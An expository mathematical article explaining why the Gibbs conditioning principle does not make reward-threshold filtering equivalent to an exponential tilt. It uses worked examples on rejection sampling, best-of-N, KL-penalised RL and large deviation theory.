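# Why the Gibbs conditioning principle needs many weakly dependent components

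## Reward thresholds, exponential tilts and relative entropy

The Gibbs conditioning principle is a theorem in large deviation theory, which studies how fast the probabilities of rare events shrink. It applies when many independent random quantities have an unusually high average. Given only that the average is high, each quantity very nearly follows its original distribution reweighted by an exponential factor that favours high values. The name comes from statistical physics, where the same pattern links the total energy of a large system to the distribution of energy in a small part of it.

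Exponential factors of this form also appear in language model training. One standard objective for raising the scores of a model's outputs on some measure is solved exactly by reweighting the original model by an exponential of the score. A cruder standard method is to sample many outputs, discard those that score below a cut-off, and train on the rest. The two methods have different target distributions, which are easy to confuse because the theorem contains both a threshold and an exponential factor.

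### A policy with four outputs

For a fixed prompt, a language model is a probability distribution over outputs, where P(y) is the probability that it produces the complete text y. In reinforcement learning (RL), a policy is a rule that picks actions, possibly at random. The reference policy is the model's distribution before any optimisation. A reward r(y) is a number for the whole output. It may come from a neural network that predicts human ratings, or from a verifier, a program that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

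A policy with four outputs is enough to illustrate the definitions, although real policies have too many outputs to list. Let the outputs a, b, c and d have rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3, and let P give them probabilities 0.40, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.15. The expected reward is then 1.15.

Now set a threshold t = 2. The truncation of P at t, or hard conditioning, drops every output with reward below t and rescales the others so that they sum to one:

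T(y) = P(y) / P(r ≥ t) if r(y) ≥ t, and 0 otherwise.

Outputs c and d have total probability 0.40 under P, so T gives them 0.25/0.40 = 0.625 and 0.15/0.40 = 0.375. Their odds stay at 5 to 3, regardless of how far each output clears the threshold.

The exponential tilt of P keeps every output and reweights it by its reward:

Q(y) = P(y) exp(λ r(y)) / Z, where Z is the sum of P(y) exp(λ r(y)) over all outputs.

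The number λ > 0 sets the strength of the tilt. At λ = log 2 (all logarithms here are natural), each extra point of reward doubles an output's weight. The four weights become 0.40, 0.40, 1.00 and 1.20, with sum Z = 3, and dividing by 3 gives the probabilities in the table. The odds of c against d change from 5:3 to 5:6. The expected reward under this tilt is exactly 2, which equals the threshold.

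| | a | b | c | d | Expected reward | Relative entropy to P (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | | |
| Reference policy | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.250 | 0.150 | 1.150 | 0 |
| Truncation at t = 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 2.375 | 0.916 |
| Tilt with λ = log 2 | 0.133 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.400 | 2.000 | 0.288 |

### Relative entropy and two projections

The last column measures how far each distribution has moved from P. The relative entropy of a distribution R to P, or KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler), is the average under R of the log ratio of the two probabilities:

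D(R||P) = sum over y of R(y) log(R(y)/P(y)).

D(R||P) is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when R equals P and positive otherwise, which follows from the inequality log x ≤ x − 1 with x = P(y)/R(y). It is infinite if R gives probability to an output that P never produces. Relative entropy is not symmetric. D(T||P) is finite, but D(P||T) is infinite because P puts 0.60 of its mass on outputs that the truncation removes.

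For the tilt, the log ratio is λ r(y) − log Z, and its average in the example is 2 log 2 − log 3, or 0.288. The truncation is simpler still. Every surviving output has the same ratio T(y)/P(y) = 1/P(r ≥ t), so the average is that constant's logarithm:

D(T||P) = −log P(r ≥ t).

Here the relative entropy is −log 0.40 = 0.916 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives the same formula for a policy that returns the first sample to land in a chosen subset. If one output in a thousand meets the threshold, the relative entropy is 6.9 nats, whatever the rewards above the threshold are.

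Suppose a developer wants the new policy to satisfy a constraint and otherwise stay as close to P as possible. The distributions that satisfy the constraint form a set, and the one with the smallest relative entropy to P is the information projection of P onto that set. The tilt and the truncation are both information projections of P, but for different constraints.

The tilt answers the demand that the expected reward be at least t. Write m(R) for the expected reward under R. Since log(Q(y)/P(y)) = λ r(y) − log Z, any R with finite relative entropy to P satisfies

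D(R||P) = D(R||Q) + λ m(R) − log Z.

Putting R = Q gives D(Q||P) = λ m(Q) − log Z, and subtracting this leaves

D(R||P) − D(Q||P) = D(R||Q) + λ (m(R) − m(Q)),

an identity that Yu (2022), in *The Entropy Method in Large Deviation Theory*, states as a lemma. Choose λ so that m(Q) = t. If R also has expected reward t or more, neither term on the right can be negative, so R is at least as far from P as the tilt is, and R ties only by being the tilt. With finitely many outputs a suitable λ exists whenever t lies strictly between the expected reward under P and the highest reward. For a lower t, P already meets the demand and is its own projection.

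The truncation answers a stricter demand, that every output the policy can produce have reward at least t. If R meets it, then P(y) = P(r ≥ t) T(y) wherever R has any mass, and so

D(R||P) = D(R||T) − log P(r ≥ t).

The second term is fixed, and the first is zero only when R = T. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) applies this to a verifier. Among all policies that always answer correctly, the filtered model is closest to the original, and it keeps the relative probabilities of the correct answers.

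A policy that never scores below 2 cannot average below 2, so the stricter set lies inside the looser one. The converse fails, because the tilt in the table averages 2 and still scores 0 or 1 more than a quarter of the time. Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, treat both kinds of condition in one framework. In their example, all of a model's outputs should be about sports (a condition on each output) and half of them should mention a female character (a condition on the average). When every condition applies to each output, the result is just P restricted to the allowed outputs and rescaled. Conditions on averages introduce the exponential factor.

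### Where the tilt arises

An RL objective that contains only the expected reward has a poor optimum. As Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out, it puts all the probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie. The usual remedy is a KL penalty: maximise m(R) − β D(R||P), where β > 0 is the price of each nat of departure from the reference policy. Now take Q to be the tilt with λ = 1/β. Rearranging the definitions gives, for every R,

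m(R) − β D(R||P) = β log Z − β D(R||Q).

Only the last term depends on R. It is zero at R = Q and negative everywhere else, so the tilt is the unique optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this argument. Korbak and his co-authors read the formula as Bayesian updating, with P as the prior and exp(r(y)/β) as the evidence. In the example, β = 1/log 2, about 1.44, yields the tilt in the table. The objective is 1.585 for the tilt, 1.15 for the reference policy and 1.053 for the truncation, so at this β truncating is worse than leaving the policy unchanged.

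Some methods use a budget instead of a price: maximise the expected reward subject to D(R||P) ≤ Δ. Yang, Salamatian and colleagues (2024), in *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the unique solution is again a tilt, with λ set so that it spends the whole budget. The subtraction identity above already contains the reason. If R spends no more than Q, the left side is zero or negative, which forces m(R) ≤ m(Q). With 0.288 nats, no policy on the four outputs can have an expected reward above 2. (A budget above −log 0.15, about 1.90 nats, is more than anyone could use here, since that much already pays for producing d every time.)

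All this describes the optimum of the objective, which a trained network may not reach. One can also approximate the tilt without training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) does this by sampling 8,192 responses per prompt from the reference policy and weighting each by an exponential of its reward, as an idealised stand-in for RL with a KL penalty.

### Where the truncation arises

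The simplest form of rejection sampling draws outputs from P until one has reward at least t, and keeps that one. The kept output is an exact sample from the truncation. The average number of draws is 1/P(r ≥ t), which is 2.5 in the example. It is more than 100 for the hardest tasks in *ReDraft, Don't Just Distill* (2026), where the model's initial success rate is below 1%.

Filtered fine-tuning trains the model on the samples that pass the filter. Supervised training raises the average log probability of its examples. When the examples come from T, this amounts to lowering D(T||R) over the policies R that the network can represent, and with enough data and capacity the trained policy reaches T. *WHALE* (2026) trains a model only on those of its own outputs that a verifier accepts, and repeatedly draws new ones from the updated model. Repeating the process does not change the ideal target,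 because truncating twice at the same threshold is the same as truncating once. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) draws four candidate reasoning traces per query, keeps those whose final answer meets a task-specific reward threshold, and applies two further filters, which leaves about a million training examples.

Rejection sampling can produce either a truncation or a tilt, depending on whether it accepts outputs by a yes-or-no reward cut-off or with a probability that rises exponentially with reward. Anil, Haque and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping*, describe a classical version of the second kind, which accepts each output y with probability exp(λ(r(y) − r_max)), where r_max is the highest possible reward. For the four outputs at λ = log 2, these probabilities are 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and 1, and the accepted outputs follow the tilt exactly.

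### Best-of-N

OpenAI's post uses "rejection sampling" for another procedure, best-of-N, which draws N outputs from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. It has no fixed threshold, because whether an output is kept depends on the rewards of the other N − 1 draws. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give its exact probabilities when no two outputs share a reward. Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw has reward at most r(y), and G(y) the probability that its reward is strictly less. Best-of-N then returns y with probability F(y)^N − G(y)^N. For N = 4, the outputs a to d have probabilities 0.026, 0.104, 0.392 and 0.478. The expected reward is 2.32, and the relative entropy to P is 0.593 nats.

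A general bound needs only N:

D(best-of-N||P) ≤ log N − (N − 1)/N.

To derive the formula, suppose rewards vary continuously, so ties never happen. The rank U = F(y) of a single draw is then uniform between 0 and 1, and best-of-N multiplies the density by N U^(N−1). The relative entropy is therefore log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log U under best-of-N. There, U is the largest of N uniform numbers, so log U averages −1/N, which gives log N − (N − 1)/N.

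OpenAI gives the formula as exact for distributions without point masses. Much of the literature also used it as an equality for language models, although each of their possible outputs is a point mass. Beirami and colleagues showed that for language models it is only an upper bound, because many values of U lead to the same output and merging them cannot increase relative entropy. At N = 4 the bound is 0.636 nats, while the true value is 0.593. The gap can be much larger. With two equally likely outputs, the true value never exceeds log 2, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. If no output has probability above δ, the gap is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, so the error is small for long, varied outputs and moderate N. For the relative entropy with its arguments reversed, D(P||best-of-N), *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the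 bound N − 1 − log N, which grows almost in proportion to N.

### The mistaken inference

The error is to infer from the Gibbs conditioning principle that conditioning on high reward gives an exponential tilt. Filtering conditions the reference policy on r(y) ≥ t, so by this inference it would produce a tilt. The optimum under a KL penalty is also an exponential tilt, so filtering and penalised RL would have the same target, and t would be just another way of choosing λ.

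The four-output policy is a counterexample to the conclusion, since the truncation gives a and b probability zero and no exponential tilt with finite λ does. The second step is wrong because the principle describes one part given the average of many parts, and here there is only one output with one reward.

Several true statements resemble the false one and make it seem plausible. If the reward takes only the values 0 and 1, the tilt approaches the truncation to correct outputs as λ grows. *ReDraft* gives the probability that remains on incorrect outputs at finite λ as (1 − p)/(p exp(λ) + 1 − p), where p is the reference policy's success rate. For p = 0.40 and λ = 2, this is still 17%. When the reward takes more than two values, even the limit differs from the truncation. In the example, the tilt concentrates on output d as λ grows without bound, whereas the threshold produces a mixture of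 c and d.

Anil and colleagues also show that any acceptance rule of this kind solves some KL-penalised problem if one replaces the reward with a multiple of the logarithm of the acceptance probability. For a threshold, this new reward is 0 above t and minus infinity below. The truncation is therefore an exponential tilt in the new reward, not in r, and only trivially so, because the exponential of the new reward is the threshold's indicator function.

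Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-N comes close to the tilt, assuming that outputs are long, that their tokens (the word fragments a model emits one at a time) are independent of one another, and that the reward adds up over the tokens. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) extends the comparison to outputs in which each token depends on the one before it, with rewards attached to neighbouring pairs. In both results, a single output has many parts, and its reward is a sum over them.

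## The conditional limit theorem for an average of independent parts

Suppose many rolls of a fair die average at least 4.5, well above the expected 3.5. Given that average, the distribution of each roll is very nearly an exponential tilt of the fair die, in which a 1 still has a probability of about 5%. If there is only one roll and it is at least 4.5, it must be a 5 or a 6, each with probability one half.

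The numbers come from a well-known puzzle that the physicist E. T. Jaynes invented to illustrate the method of maximum entropy, according to *The Brandeis Dice Problem and Statistical Mechanics* (van Enk, 2014). In Jaynes's version, which appears in Predictive Science Lab's *The Principle of Maximum Entropy for Discrete Random Variables*, the average of many tosses was 4.5, nothing else is known about the die, and the task is to assign probabilities to the next toss. Jaynes chose the distribution with the highest entropy among those with mean 4.5. This distribution also has the smallest relative entropy to a fair die, because the two quantities add up to log 6.

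For an unknown die, this answer is a guess. The lecture slides in CWI's *Maximum Entropy* give the example of a die that lands only on 4 and 5, equally often, which also averages 4.5. The conditional limit theorem assumes that the die is fair and the rolls are independent, so the distribution of one roll given the average can be calculated. As the number of rolls grows, this distribution approaches the one Jaynes chose.

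### The statement

Let X₁, …, Xₙ be independent draws from a distribution P, which describes a single part, such as one roll of a die, rather than a whole output. Each outcome x has a value v(x), such as the number of spots, and m(R) is the expected value of v under a distribution R. Let Aₙ be the event that the average of v(X₁), …, v(Xₙ) is at least t, and let Qₙ be the distribution of X₁ given Aₙ. By symmetry, every other part has the same distribution given Aₙ.

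The theorem has three conditions:

- The threshold t is above the mean m(P).
- The threshold is reachable, with room to spare: P gives positive probability to values above t.
- For some λ > 0, the average Z of exp(λ v) under P is finite (an exponential moment), and the tilt Q(x) = P(x) exp(λ v(x))/Z has mean exactly t.

Under these conditions, D(Qₙ||Q) tends to zero as n grows. By Pinsker's inequality, the probabilities that Qₙ and Q give to any event differ by at most √(D(Qₙ||Q)/2), so the probabilities under Qₙ converge to those under Q uniformly over all events.

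If t were below the mean, the law of large numbers would make Aₙ almost certain for large n, so conditioning on it would change almost nothing. The limit would be P, with λ = 0. If t were the highest possible value, such as 6 for the die, every part would have to take that value, and no finite λ gives a tilt that puts all its probability there.

When v takes finitely many values, the third condition follows from the other two because the mean of the tilt rises continuously with λ towards the highest value of v. Tel Aviv University's *Large and moderate deviations* (2015) therefore states the finite version with only the first two conditions. When v is unbounded, the third condition can fail, and a single part may then account for the whole excess. In *An extension of Sanov's theorem*, Léonard and Najim prove a version of the principle for cases where only some exponential moments are finite.

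For the die, Predictive Science Lab solves for λ numerically and obtains 0.371. Each extra spot therefore multiplies a face's probability by 1.45. The last row of the table gives the six tilted probabilities, and the rows above it give the exact distribution of one roll when one, two or four rolls average at least 4.5.

| Number of rolls averaged | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
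| One | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 5.50 |
| Two | 0 | 0 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.300 | 0.400 | 5.00 |
| Four | 0.019 | 0.049 | 0.097 | 0.170 | 0.272 | 0.393 | 4.81 |
| Limit (the tilt) | 0.054 | 0.079 | 0.114 | 0.165 | 0.240 | 0.347 | 4.50 |

These rows come from counting. Two rolls average at least 4.5 when they total at least 9, which happens for 10 of the 36 pairs. The first roll is 3 in one of these pairs (3, 6), 4 in two, 5 in three and 6 in four. A roll can be below 4.5 because another roll can make up the deficit. With four rolls, 206 of the 1,296 sequences qualify, and a roll of 1 is possible if the other three total at least 17.

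### Cramér's theorem

The proof needs an estimate of how unlikely Aₙ is. Cramér's theorem supplies it:

−(1/n) log P(Aₙ) → I(t), where I(t) is the smallest D(R||P) among distributions R with m(R) ≥ t.

The rate function I(t) is the exponential rate, in nats per part, at which the probability of an average of t or more falls as the number of parts grows. The previous section showed that the tilt solves this minimisation problem, so I(t) = D(Q||P) = λt − log Z.

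Half of the theorem takes only a line or two. Let S be the sum of the n values. Whenever Aₙ happens, S is at least nt, so exp(λ(S − nt)) is at least 1. The probability of Aₙ is therefore no greater than the average of that exponential. Since the parts are independent, this average is Zⁿ exp(−nλt), and so

P(Aₙ) ≤ exp(−n(λt − log Z)) = exp(−n I(t)).

The bound holds for every n. For the die, I(4.5) = 0.178 nats, so the probability that 100 fair rolls average at least 4.5 is at most exp(−17.8), or less than 2 in 100 million. The proof below also gives the other half of the theorem, that the probability is not much smaller than this bound.

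### Sanov's theorem

Cramér's theorem concerns only the average. Many different mixtures of outcomes have the same average, and Sanov's theorem gives their relative probabilities.

The empirical distribution Lₙ of n draws lists the observed frequencies: the fraction of rolls that came up 1, the fraction that came up 2, and so on. The average of v over the draws is m(Lₙ), so Aₙ is the event that Lₙ lies in the set Γ of distributions with mean at least t. Sanov proved in 1957 that the probability that Lₙ is close to a given distribution R shrinks like exp(−n D(R||P)). For a set such as Γ, the smallest relative entropy in the set determines the exponent.

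If there are k possible outcomes, two counting facts are enough to prove this. First, n draws can produce at most (n + 1)^k different empirical distributions. Second, the probability that Lₙ equals a particular one of these, R, is at most exp(−n D(R||P)) and at least that bound divided by (n + 1)^k. The number of empirical distributions grows only as a power of n, while their probabilities shrink exponentially at rates set by their relative entropies. For large n, nearly all the probability of Γ therefore comes from distributions whose relative entropy is close to the minimum. *A simple proof of Sanov's theorem* (Csiszár, 2006) uses the same two facts as the starting point for the general case.

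A smaller example from Tel Aviv University shows the counting. Let each part be −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the required average be t = 3/7. The tilt has λ = log 2 and gives the three values probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. In 70 draws, these frequencies correspond to ten draws of −1, twenty of 0 and forty of 1, which total 30. Forty draws of 0 and thirty of 1 also total 30. Every individual sequence of 70 draws is equally likely, but the first mixture has 30,045,015 times as many sequences as the second, the number of ways to choose 10 things from 30. Given only that the average is 3/7, the first mixture is therefore about 30 million times as likely as the second.

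The same reasoning yields a version of the theorem. For any fixed neighbourhood of the tilt Q, there is an ε > 0 such that every distribution in Γ outside the neighbourhood has relative entropy at least D(Q||P) + ε. The probability that Lₙ lies outside the neighbourhood, given Aₙ, therefore falls to zero exponentially in n, so Lₙ converges in probability to Q given Aₙ. The n parts all have the same distribution Qₙ given Aₙ, so Qₙ is the conditional expectation of Lₙ and also converges to Q.

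### The entropy proof

Yu gives a proof, following Csiszár's work of 1984, that needs no counting and works for infinitely many outcomes too. Let Pⁿ be the joint distribution of the n parts before conditioning, and Tₙ their joint distribution given Aₙ. Since Tₙ is a truncation of Pⁿ, the earlier formula for its relative entropy gives

−log P(Aₙ) = D(Tₙ||Pⁿ).

The parts are independent under Pⁿ, which makes it possible to split the right-hand side into a contribution from each part and one from the dependence between them:

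D(Tₙ||Pⁿ) = Cₙ + n D(Qₙ||P).

Here Cₙ is the relative entropy of Tₙ with respect to n independent draws from Qₙ. It measures how dependent the conditioning makes the parts. For two dice, −log P(A₂) is 1.281 nats, of which the dependence between the rolls contributes 0.257 and each roll contributes 0.512. Since Cₙ is never negative, dropping it leaves an inequality, the superadditivity of relative entropy, which says that the relative entropy of the whole is at least the sum of the relative entropies of its parts.

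Now divide by n:

(∗) D(Qₙ||P) ≤ −(1/n) log P(Aₙ).

By Cramér's theorem, the right-hand side of (∗) tends to D(Q||P). So in the limit, the conditional distribution of a single part is no farther from P, in relative entropy, than the tilted distribution Q is.

The subtraction identity from the previous section completes the argument. Whenever Aₙ happens, the n values average at least t. All the parts have the same distribution Qₙ given Aₙ, so m(Qₙ) ≥ t. For Qₙ, the identity reads

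D(Qₙ||P) − D(Q||P) = D(Qₙ||Q) + λ(m(Qₙ) − t).

The last term is at least zero. Dropping it gives the Pythagorean inequality for projections, D(Qₙ||P) ≥ D(Qₙ||Q) + D(Q||P), which resembles the rule for squared distances in geometry. Together with (∗), it yields

D(Qₙ||Q) ≤ −(1/n) log P(Aₙ) − D(Q||P).

The right-hand side tends to zero, which proves the theorem. The same inequalities show that m(Qₙ) tends to t from above, so for large n an average that reaches t is typically only slightly above it. In the table, the mean falls from 5.50 for one roll to 4.81 for four.

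This argument relied on the half of Cramér's theorem that is still to be proved, the one that stops P(Aₙ) from being too small. Choose a distribution R with m(R) > t, and let pₙ be the probability of Aₙ when the parts come from R. By the law of large numbers, pₙ tends to 1. Let Rₙ be the joint distribution of n independent draws from R, given Aₙ. Separating the sequences that satisfy Aₙ from those that do not gives

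n D(R||P) ≥ pₙ D(Rₙ||Pⁿ) − log 2,

where log 2 is the most that the entropy of a yes-no event can be. Among all joint distributions that always satisfy Aₙ, the truncation Tₙ is closest to Pⁿ. So −log P(Aₙ) cannot exceed D(Rₙ||Pⁿ), and

−(1/n) log P(Aₙ) ≤ (D(R||P) + (log 2)/n)/pₙ.

As n grows, the right-hand side tends to D(R||P). If R is Q mixed with a small share of P restricted to values above t, then D(R||P) falls to D(Q||P) as the share shrinks to zero. This step uses the condition that P gives values above t positive probability.

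### The same proof with one part

All of these inequalities remain true for n = 1, but they are no longer useful. The joint distribution T₁ and the distribution of a single part Q₁ are both the truncation of P. There is no dependence to drop and dividing by n changes nothing, so (∗) becomes an equality, which is just the formula for the relative entropy of a truncation. Neither the final bound nor the relative entropy it limits needs to be near zero. For one roll of the die, the bound is log 3 − 0.178 = 0.920 nats, and the actual relative entropy of the uniform distribution on 5 and 6 to the tilt is 0.549 nats.

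What the division by n accomplishes is clearest before it takes place. Multiply the final bound by n, and it becomes −log P(Aₙ) − n D(Q||P), the total by which the cost of the event exceeds n times the cost of the tilt. For one, two and four rolls this excess is 0.920, 0.925 and 1.126 nats. It hardly changes, but more rolls share it. The bound per roll falls to 0.462 and then 0.282 nats, and the actual relative entropy to the tilt falls faster, to 0.148 and then 0.028. (How fast the convergence is in general, and for which distributions, is a separate question.)

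Sanov's theorem is just as uninformative for one draw. The empirical distribution of a single draw is a point mass, which puts probability one on the outcome that occurred. One roll of a die has only six possible empirical distributions, and of these, only the point masses on 5 and 6 lie in Γ. The tilt also lies in Γ and has a lower relative entropy to P than either of them, but it cannot be the empirical distribution of a single roll. Since the die is fair, the two point masses are equally likely after conditioning.

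### From Vasicek to Csiszár

Physicists had a form of this result long before the general theorem. In 1922 Darwin and Fowler derived the distribution of energy among the particles of a large system whose total energy is fixed. Vasicek (1980), in *A Conditional Law of Large Numbers*, proved the probabilistic statement for independent draws from a finite set. Given the averages of one or more quantities, the observed frequencies converge in probability to the distribution with the maximum relative entropy. (Vasicek's relative entropy has the opposite sign from the one here, so his maximum is the minimum of D.)

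In *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability*, Van Campenhout and Cover (1981) studied the conditional distribution of a single part rather than the frequencies. They also went beyond finite sets, to distributions with densities and to unbounded values on an evenly spaced grid. They conditioned on the average being exactly t, and their proof shows especially clearly where the exponential comes from.

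Take parts with whole-number values, such as die rolls. Tilting every part by the same λ multiplies the probability of a sequence by exp(λS)/Zⁿ, where S is its sum. Sequences with the same sum all gain the same factor, so the distribution of the sequence given its sum is the same before and after tilting. One may therefore choose the λ that makes t the mean, and pretend that the parts came from Q all along. Under Q, a sum of nt is typical, and

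P(X₁ = x given S = nt) = Q(x) × (probability that the other n − 1 values sum to nt − v(x)) / (probability that all n sum to nt),

with both probabilities on the right computed under Q. As n grows, the effect of one part on so large a sum fades, the ratio tends to 1, and Q(x) is left. For n = 1 there are no other values, and their sum is always 0. The numerator is then 1 if v(x) = t and 0 otherwise, so all that remains is the obvious fact that a part whose value is t has value t.

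Conditioning on an exact average raises an arithmetical difficulty that conditioning on a threshold does not. If the possible values are 0, π and 5, an average of exactly π forces every part to equal π, however large n is, because no combination that includes a 5 can produce it. Van Campenhout and Cover need regularity conditions to exclude such cases. They also review a theorem Lanford published in 1973, which conditions on the average lying in an interval and holds without those regularity conditions. When v is bounded and the whole interval is above the mean, the limit is the tilt whose mean is the interval's lower end, a result very close to the theorem for a threshold.

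Csiszár's *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984) extended these results in four ways. It allowed the empirical distribution to lie in much more general convex sets than those defined by a few averages. It covered cases in which no distribution in the set attains the smallest relative entropy. It strengthened the mode of convergence to relative entropy, the form stated above. It also showed that, given the condition, all n parts jointly behave almost like independent draws from the limit, a property Csiszár named asymptotic quasi-independence.

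The joint result for a threshold follows from the proof above with little extra work. Replace Pⁿ by Qⁿ, the distribution of n independent draws from the tilt. The log ratio of Qⁿ to Pⁿ is λS − n log Z, and S is at least nt on Aₙ, so

D(Tₙ||Qⁿ) ≤ −log P(Aₙ) − n D(Q||P).

The right-hand side is again the total excess, which grows more slowly than n. If the sequence is divided into blocks of ten parts, superadditivity implies that the blocks' relative entropies sum to at most this excess, so the relative entropy of any one block to ten independent draws from Q tends to zero. The relative entropy of the whole sequence does not. Independent draws from Q average less than t about half the time, while the conditioned sequence never does, so D(Tₙ||Qⁿ) stays near log 2 or above it. For any n, the joint distribution of all the parts is a truncation, and only the distribution of a few parts approaches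 the tilted one.

Dembo and Zeitouni later introduced the name "Gibbs conditioning principle", according to *Gibbs conditioning principle for log-concave independent random variables* (Cator and Ferrari, 2026). Cator and Ferrari's theorem doesn't require the parts to be identically distributed. The parts are independent, take non-negative integer values, and have log-concave distributions, meaning that the ratio of each probability to the one before it never increases. Conditional on the sum exceeding its expected value under a common tilt λ, the distribution of each part converges to its original distribution tilted by λ.

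Cator and Ferrari require, roughly, that the variance of the sum grow without limit, so here too a large number of parts is not enough by itself. They illustrate why with normal distributions. Tilting a normal distribution shifts its mean without changing its variance. If the variances of infinitely many parts have a finite total, the first part accounts for a fixed share of that total. Conditioning on the sum then changes that part's variance as well as its mean, so the result is not a tilt, however many parts are added.

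## A threshold on one output's reward gives a truncation

If a filter keeps a single output exactly when its reward is at least t, the kept output follows the truncation T by definition, for every reward distribution and every threshold. It is less obvious how far T is from the exponential tilts, or whether a high enough threshold could bring T close to them.

### Outputs with the same reward keep their odds

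The truncation and the tilt both multiply P(y) by a weight that depends only on y's reward. Two outputs with the same reward get the same weight, so the ratio of their probabilities is the same as under P, unless the truncation removes both. Balasundaram and Rameshwar's *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* proves this for tilts on general output spaces, including continuous ones.

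So T and Q can differ only in how often each reward occurs. For R = T or R = Q, the log ratio log(R(y)/P(y)) also depends only on the reward, so D(R||P) equals the relative entropy between the reward's distributions under R and under P. We can therefore compare T with Q by comparing two distributions of a single number, even though the set of possible texts is enormous.

Best-of-N also has this property if it breaks ties at random, and so does a penalty with the arguments of the relative entropy reversed. In *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) maximise m(R) − β D(P||R), with the current policy as P, and obtain R(y) = β P(y)/(c − r(y)), where the constant c makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight still depends only on the reward, but it is a reciprocal instead of the usual exponential, which comes from using D(R||P) as the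 penalty.

The fixed odds can limit diversity. Suppose that under P a correct proof by induction is 99 times as likely as a correct proof by contradiction, and that both have reward 1. The proof by induction remains 99 times as likely under every tilt and every truncation that keeps both proofs. Lowering the penalty doesn't change this, because λ cancels from the odds. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that a weak penalty and equal rewards for correct answers tend to specify a target concentrated on one kind of output.

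A weak penalty can also exaggerate small differences in reward. At β = 0.001, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies an output's odds by exp(10), or about 22,000, while a truncation leaves the odds unchanged if both outputs pass the threshold. Two outputs are equally likely under the tilt when r(y) + β log P(y) is the same for both, so GX-Chen and colleagues propose raising the rewards of good but rare outputs until this holds. The new reward depends on P, so the tilt can change the odds between outputs whose original rewards were equal.

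### No finite tilt is a truncation

Suppose the threshold excludes something, so P(r < t) > 0. As with the four-output policy, a tilt with finite λ still gives the excluded outputs some probability, so it cannot equal T, and D(Q||T) is infinite. In the other direction the relative entropy is usually finite, and it splits into two terms:

D(T||Q) = −log Q(r ≥ t) + D(T||Q⁺),

where Q⁺ is the tilt Q truncated at t. The first term is the cost of the probability that Q leaves below the threshold. The second measures how much the tilt changes the odds among outputs above it. Raising λ shrinks the first term but increases the second, unless all the rewards above the threshold are equal.

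The best compromise is the tilt with the same expected reward as T. For that tilt, the subtraction identity from the first section reduces to

D(T||Q) = D(T||P) − D(Q||P),

so the distance from the truncation to its closest tilt is exactly the extra relative entropy that the truncation spends to reach the same expected reward. For the four-output policy truncated at t = 2, this is 0.295 nats.

### A normal reward

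Let the reward have a standard normal distribution under P. The tilt is then normal with mean λ and variance 1, so D(Q||P) = λ²/2. Truncation at t = 1 keeps the upper 15.9% of the distribution and rescales it to have total probability 1. The table compares the truncation with three tilts: one whose mean is the threshold, one with the truncation's mean, and one with the truncation's relative entropy to P.

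| | Mean | Variance | Relative entropy to P (nats) | Probability below 1 | Probability above 3 | Relative entropy of T to it (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.841 | 0.001 | 1.841 |
| Truncation at t = 1 | 1.525 | 0.199 | 1.841 | 0 | 0.009 | 0 |
| Tilt, λ = 1 | 1.000 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.023 | 0.816 |
| Tilt, λ = 1.525 | 1.525 | 1 | 1.163 | 0.300 | 0.070 | 0.678 |
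| Tilt, λ = 1.919 | 1.919 | 1 | 1.841 | 0.179 | 0.140 | 0.756 |

Someone who applied the Gibbs conditioning principle to this single reward would predict the tilt with λ = 1, and half of that tilt's outputs would fail the filter. The tilt with λ = 1.525 has the same mean reward as the truncation, but 30% of its outputs fall below the threshold, and 7% have rewards above 3, compared with 0.9% for the truncation. The truncation's KL divergence from the original distribution is 1.841 nats, and a tilt with the same divergence would have an expected reward of 1.919.

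### Raising the threshold does not replace adding parts

Large deviation theory concerns rare events, so the next table shows whether a high enough threshold makes the truncation look like a tilt even for one output. For a normal reward, it compares the truncation at t with the tilt of mean t as t rises.

| Threshold t | P(r ≥ t) | D(T‖P) | D(Q‖P) | Ratio of the two | D(T‖Q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
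| 1 | 0.159 | 1.841 | 0.5 | 3.68 | 0.816 |
| 2 | 0.023 | 3.783 | 2 | 1.89 | 1.037 |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.360 | 8 | 1.30 | 1.458 |
| 8 | 6.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 35.013 | 32 | 1.09 | 2.043 |

The ratio of the two costs tends to 1, and anyone who looked only at that column would conclude that the distributions converge. The last column shows that they move apart. For large t, the probability P(r ≥ t) is close to exp(−t²/2)/(t√(2π)), and the reward of a kept output exceeds t by about 1/t on average. Putting both into the formula for the relative entropy gives

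D(T||Q) ≈ log t + ½ log(2π) − 1 = log t − 0.08.

The truncation puts nearly all its probability in an interval whose width is of order 1/t, while the tilt always has standard deviation 1. This difference in width accounts for the logarithm of t. Matching the means instead changes little, because the means of T and Q already differ by only about 1/t.

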